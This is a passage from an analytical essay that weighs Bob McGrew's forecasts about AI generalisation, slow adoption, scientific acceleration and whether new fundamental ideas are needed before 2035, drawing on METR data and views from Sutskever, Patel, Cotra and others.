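McGrew's answer to this difficulty is that intelligence generalises. He calls it a "thin problem", meaning that an improvement in one place applies everywhere, and says that work on mathematics makes a model better at legal reasoning. If he is right, a laboratory can improve a model's legal reasoning by training it on problems with answer keys.

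Some evidence supports him. The OpenAI team that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 mathematics olympiad used general techniques, and its model wrote proofs that only people could grade. METR has also found time horizons growing exponentially in fields other than software. But the horizons differ greatly between fields. METR expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a model can be improving in every field and still be years behind in one of them.

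METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are improving at tasks of this kind too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

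Even between two fields with checkable answers, the gains don't match exactly. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model scored a record 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. On the software version it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The differences are small, and both models are strong in both subjects, but if the problem were perfectly thin, the same model would have come first in each.

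These comparisons can't settle McGrew's example, because laboratories train their models on many subjects at once. A model that improves at law may have had more training in law. A proper test would be to give one of two identical models extra reinforcement learning in mathematics, then compare both on legal questions. The results so far support a weaker version of his claim, in which ability spreads from checkable work to work that needs judgement, but slowly and incompletely.

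### Why adoption is slow

McGrew told Y Combinator that the slow spread of AI was a deep mystery. He said people in 2018 would have predicted that a model that could hold a conversation, look at things, write code and draw pictures would immediately put everyone who works on a laptop out of a job. By January 2025 such models had existed for years, and he could hardly see their effect in the productivity statistics.

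His explanation, given to Unsupervised Learning the month before, is that AI automates tasks, while a job consists of many tasks, usually including some that AI can't do. In programming, AI takes over the routine code first and the decisions about what the program should do last. He compares this with an engineer who expects a feature to take two weeks and finds after starting that it is far more complicated. An agent in a company also needs information about who does what, what colleagues have already tried and what they dislike, and much of this is scattered across messages and documents. He told Sequoia Capital that workers often can't describe their own jobs because in practice they don't follow one procedure.

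OpenAI's data on its own staff fit this explanation. *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how coding agents speed up the company's research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents complete 46 per cent of the delegated tasks that take researchers two to four hours. Results vary widely by task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeed at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but fail at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. Inference code has to be fast, and McGrew gave hidden effects on performance as an example of work to leave to people.

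In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the blogger Ramez Naam argues from the same data that METR's horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. He extrapolates METR's trend to 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success and calls this 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would then be about 12 minutes. This overstates the gap, since METR has now measured about 27 hours at only 50 per cent success. But even an 80 per cent horizon of 3 to 7 hours would be 15 to 35 times as long as 12 minutes. Researchers at OpenAI can give an agent an afternoon's work and have it finished nearly half the time, but the agent succeeds four times out of five only on very short jobs.

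Much of the gap probably comes from how tidy METR's tasks are. Each one is self-contained and has a clear measure of success, and METR likens its human testers to new hires who don't know the project. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

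McGrew's account explains why a model can be impressive and still replace few people. It is less useful for predicting when that will change, because he doesn't say which tasks will stay hard to automate or for how long. He does expect fields that can tolerate errors to be automated first.

### Whether science speeds up

Science has a similar problem. In January 2025 McGrew expected AI to automate the scientist before the person who carries out the experiments, which would make experiments the bottleneck. He thought this could lead to very fast progress, but guessed that people would look back, find science going only about 30 per cent faster, and wonder why it wasn't 300 times faster. This could easily happen, because making a process 300 times faster requires AI to remove 99.7 per cent of the time it takes, compared with 23 per cent for a 30 per cent speedup. Almost nothing could be left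 for people or laboratory equipment to do at the old speed.

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and they said it saved them almost seven hours a week on average. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

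This is close to what McGrew predicted, although the survey measures scientists' impressions, not the pace of discovery. If scientists work 40 hours a week and put all the saved time back into research, they get about 21 per cent more done. If hypotheses are piling up untested, discovery is probably speeding up by less.

Research on AI may be an exception, because its experiments run on computers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI probably accounts for most of the speed-up. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.) METR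 saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

OpenAI is more cautious about its own research. In an earlier post, from September 2026, it reported that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but said that overall progress probably wouldn't speed up as much because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. People there still set the priorities and judge which results are worth pursuing, the kind of work McGrew thought required taste.

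## Third claim: no new fundamental idea is needed before 2035

In June 2025, Sequoia Capital's interviewer asked McGrew what else AI would need besides pre-training, post-training and reasoning. He said there was nothing else, and warned that this might be controversial. He expects people looking back from 2030 or 2035 to name three fundamental concepts: the transformer (the neural-network design behind modern language models) applied to language, scaled-up pre-training, and reasoning. He sees a growing ability to handle images, sound and other data as part of all three. "We're not going to see anything new and fundamental," he said.

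McGrew had been moving towards this claim for six months. In December 2024, in the interview that Wallstreetcn translated, he called reasoning the last fundamental challenge on the way to human-level intelligence, a view he said was common at OpenAI and other leading laboratories. In January 2025 he told Y Combinator that researchers had solved it. According to VoiceTube's subtitles, he said language models had entered a "pure scaling regime" and no longer depended on someone inventing a technique from scratch.

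The December claim is about what human-level AI requires, while the June one is a forecast of what researchers will find. If a laboratory reached human level with existing ideas and somebody then discovered a better idea in 2032, McGrew's December claim would be right but his June forecast would be wrong.

McGrew doesn't think the remaining work will be easy. Scaling is a problem of hardware, data and optimisation at once, and he says it takes up almost all of a laboratory's effort. He considers new architectures overhyped because they tend to fail when scaled up, but says one that still worked at scale would deserve the attention. He says of his forecast, "I think I'm right. I kind of hope I'm wrong," because being wrong would be more fun.

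He also gives no date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across the board, because he doubts it will arrive at a clear moment. He expects automation to spread from task to task until it seems mundane. In his view, people will still think their boss is an idiot when they ride to the office in self-driving cars and direct many AIs there.

### The argument from 2020

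McGrew's evidence is the roadmap that OpenAI's research leaders had in 2020, which ranged from more pre-training to computer use and test-time compute. Over the next five years, OpenAI carried it out with GPT-4, models that handled images and speech, Operator and o1. McGrew infers that people at the leading laboratories can see fundamental ideas coming years ahead, and because he sees no more coming, he expects none.

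But reasoning was on that list as an unsolved problem. OpenAI didn't have a method that convinced its researchers until late 2023, and McGrew counts reasoning as one of his three fundamental concepts. So the 2020 roadmap was accurate even though a fundamental idea was still missing, and the same could be true of a roadmap drawn up in 2025.

A roadmap's accuracy also depends on when it was written. In 2017, OpenAI was working on a robot hand and a video game, and its official theory was that it would reach AGI by publishing papers. McGrew says nobody expected the method behind GPT-1 to work, and that Alec Radford had to persevere with it for years. A roadmap from 2017 would probably have missed language models. The 2020 roadmap did so well partly because it came just after a breakthrough whose consequences took years to work out. McGrew could reply that 2025 also came just after a breakthrough,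 but that supports a forecast of about five years better than a ten-year one.

A crude base rate also suggests that the claim is wrong. The transformer dates from 2017, and two more of McGrew's fundamental concepts followed in the next seven years. At that rate, about three more would appear in a decade, and if such ideas arrive at random, the chance of getting none is about 6 per cent. McGrew would reject the comparison because he thinks the list of fundamental concepts is complete. But the roadmap is evidence that insiders had good foresight, and gives little reason to think the list is complete.

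His forecast is also hard to reconcile with his analogy to Moore's law, in which progress continues because a new S-curve begins as an old one flattens. He thinks pre-training has reached diminishing returns and that reasoning will slow down too. Without a fourth curve, overall progress should slow well before 2035, unless refinements to the existing ideas contribute far more than he usually suggests.

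### What counts as fundamental

Whether this claim holds depends largely on what counts as a new idea rather than a refinement. Even the transformer is debatable, since by a strict enough standard it was a good combination of existing parts. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes that many researchers had already seen the value of attention, the mechanism at the transformer's core, before the transformer paper appeared. He also reports the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

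In January 2025, McGrew made a more useful distinction between getting a technique to work at all, which can take years, and scaling it. Once a technique works, researchers can reach a scaling law, a regular relationship between the compute they put in and the results they get. They can then add compute or look for ways to use it more efficiently. On this basis, an idea is fundamental if it provides a new way of turning compute into ability.

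Large teams of agents would then probably count as a refinement. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, by writing 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. A single agent at the same speed would have needed about a century. Noam Brown, who now works on such systems, says in Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026) that they scale test-time compute in parallel because nobody wants to wait years for one long chain of thought. He says this is less efficient, since no single agent has the whole context.

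Progress in pre-training also looks like refinement. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel describes a study he funded in which the Princeton student Jerry Han compared public training datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the improvement than better architectures, and the data improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text.

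Video is harder to reconcile with McGrew's claim. In December 2024 he described Sora, OpenAI's video generator, as the culmination of a long effort to extend language-model techniques to other kinds of data. OpenAI has since shut down video generation. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Alex Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that Sora belonged to "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models and that the company lacked the resources to pursue both. Speech and image generation do run on the GPT design, as McGrew expected. But OpenAI is continuing the Sora research for robotics, and if robots turn out to need that branch, McGrew's list of three concepts centred on language will be incomplete.

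### What Sutskever thinks is missing

McGrew remembers looking at GPT-3 in 2020 with Ilya Sutskever, among others. Sutskever now runs a rival company, Safe Superintelligence, and sees the situation very differently from McGrew. In *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview with Patel from 25 November 2025, he divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He thinks the field is now returning to research, "just with big computers", and doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

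Sutskever's main reason is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he says models are like an extreme version of the first. Laboratories have to choose which tasks to use in reinforcement learning, and he suspects that they often take inspiration from the benchmarks they want a new model to do well on. This could explain why a model can excel at a hard test but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and later bring back the first.

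Evolution might explain why people learn to see or walk so easily, but it can hardly have prepared them for mathematics or programming. Sutskever concludes that people have a better way of learning, and that machines could have one too. He also thinks the term AGI has misled researchers into trying to build a finished mind that can already do everything. "A human being is not an AGI," he says, because people know little and rely on continual learning from experience. He imagines a superintelligent 15-year-old who could learn any job.

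Some readers took Sutskever to mean that scaling was finished. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that he corrected this three days later, saying that existing methods would keep delivering improvements without stalling but that "something important" would still be missing.

The correction makes Sutskever's view harder to test, because rapid progress no longer counts against it. The mathematical results of 2026 show that models can go much further without the missing principle than many people expected, but mathematics is also where they can practise most and check their own work. Sutskever says he has ideas about the principle but won't discuss them, so outsiders can't judge whether it would be a fourth concept or a better form of reinforcement learning. He also has a commercial interest in the answer, because his company has raised $3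 billion, far less than its rivals, and its strategy makes most sense if ideas matter more than scale.

### How OpenAI's leaders reply

A released model normally has fixed parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It can use whatever is in its context, such as instructions, examples and earlier attempts, but it loses this when the context ends unless software saves it. By early 2026, new laboratories were forming to work on continual learning and some researchers had left OpenAI to pursue it, according to the interviewer in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*.

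Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, agrees that "continual learning is the key" but says that OpenAI is already building it. He says GPT-3 excited people because it could learn from examples in its context, and that the purpose of scaling up the models and then training them with reinforcement learning was to make them better at this. He thinks scaling both kinds of training has brought the most progress so far, but adds that "there are certainly more ideas and steps to take". McGrew's forecast is correct only if all of those ideas are refinements rather than new fundamental ideas.

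Experience could settle this disagreement. If a model with a long context and good notes can learn a job over several months as well as a new employee does, McGrew's list is probably complete. If the model has to keep changing its parameters as it works, without damaging what it already knows, the method for doing that could reasonably count as a fourth concept.

Brockman is more confident than Pachocki. He told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had definitively answered the question of how far text models can go, saying "it is going to go to AGI". He cited a physicist who had worked on a problem for some time and then got a solution from OpenAI's model in 12 hours. That result is impressive, but it doesn't show whether a model can keep learning on the job. Brockman was also defending a decision to concentrate scarce computing power on the GPT models. When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss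 something as a result, he said, "absolutely, yes".

### Letting AI find the missing idea

Patel has long argued that models' inability to learn the way people do limits their usefulness, and early in 2026 he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In November he announced that he had changed his mind and now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

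Patel still thinks that models lack some learning abilities. He says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's work. But the speed of progress in mathematics changed his mind, because he thinks AI research resembles mathematics. Both reward persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, and AI research has measures of success that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts unseen text. He expects automated researchers to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and to produce the missing learning abilities along the way.

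Automated AI research poses a different kind of threat to McGrew's forecast. Pachocki's interviewer says that OpenAI is aiming for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, McGrew will be right only if almost seven years of automated research produce no fundamental new idea. Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. An AI with that weakness might only refine what already exists. Patel replies that a laboratory needs methods that work, and that deep learning has come this far without much new theory.

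Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a software-only singularity in the next three years. In this scenario, AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed stock of computing power, and each improvement speeds up the next. His estimate is low because he thinks the evidence that this loop would run for long is too weak. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who debated him, puts the chance above 50 per cent. He expects weaknesses such as models' need for huge amounts of data to disappear quickly once AI does the research.

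Erdil's date is compatible with McGrew's forecast, which doesn't cover when full automation will arrive. Patel and Kokotajlo give much earlier dates, which fit the forecast less well because both expect AI to learn in ways that current models can't.

### Whether reasoning has slowed down

McGrew also made a forecast that could be tested in less than ten years. A new technique comes with an overhang of easy improvements in compute, data and algorithms. He expected reasoning to use up its overhang, after which, he said, progress would get "slower and slower".

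AI progress as a whole has sped up since then. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly, and METR had already estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. The estimate also rests largely on tasks with clear answers.

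Faster progress overall doesn't refute a forecast about reasoning alone, because the extra speed could have come from elsewhere. Some probably came from pre-training. Loss figures that Pachocki and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published show that pre-training improved at both companies in 2026, and Brockman described a forthcoming OpenAI model, code-named Spud, as a new base model containing about two years of research. Reasoning was improving too. Pachocki reported encouraging signs that reinforcement learning would scale in subjects where answers are hard to check, and the Navier–Stokes proof came from using test-time compute on a new scale.

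AI-assisted research is a cause of another kind, because it speeds up the search for improvements to both. METR's tentative estimate is that it accounts for about 80 per cent of Anthropic's current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much extra research labour this implies:

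1. A model's ability depends on training compute and on better methods. If training compute grows at its usual rate, methods must improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so labour must increase between four and nine times.
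3. Each new improvement is harder to find than the last, which raises the figure to perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

In the last step, McGrew's overhang runs out. According to Cotra, easy improvements are disappearing even faster than before, but AI has increased the amount of research more than enough to compensate. So McGrew could be right that each advance takes more work but wrong to expect slower progress from month to month. He didn't mention AI-assisted research when he made the forecast.

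Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gives AI too much credit. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company whose researchers work faster also has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If research compute stays fixed, doubling the rate takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If research compute also doubles, twice the labour is enough. Once he allows for an increase in research compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

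None of these estimates separates the gains in reasoning from the gains in pre-training, so outsiders can't yet tell whether reasoning itself has slowed.
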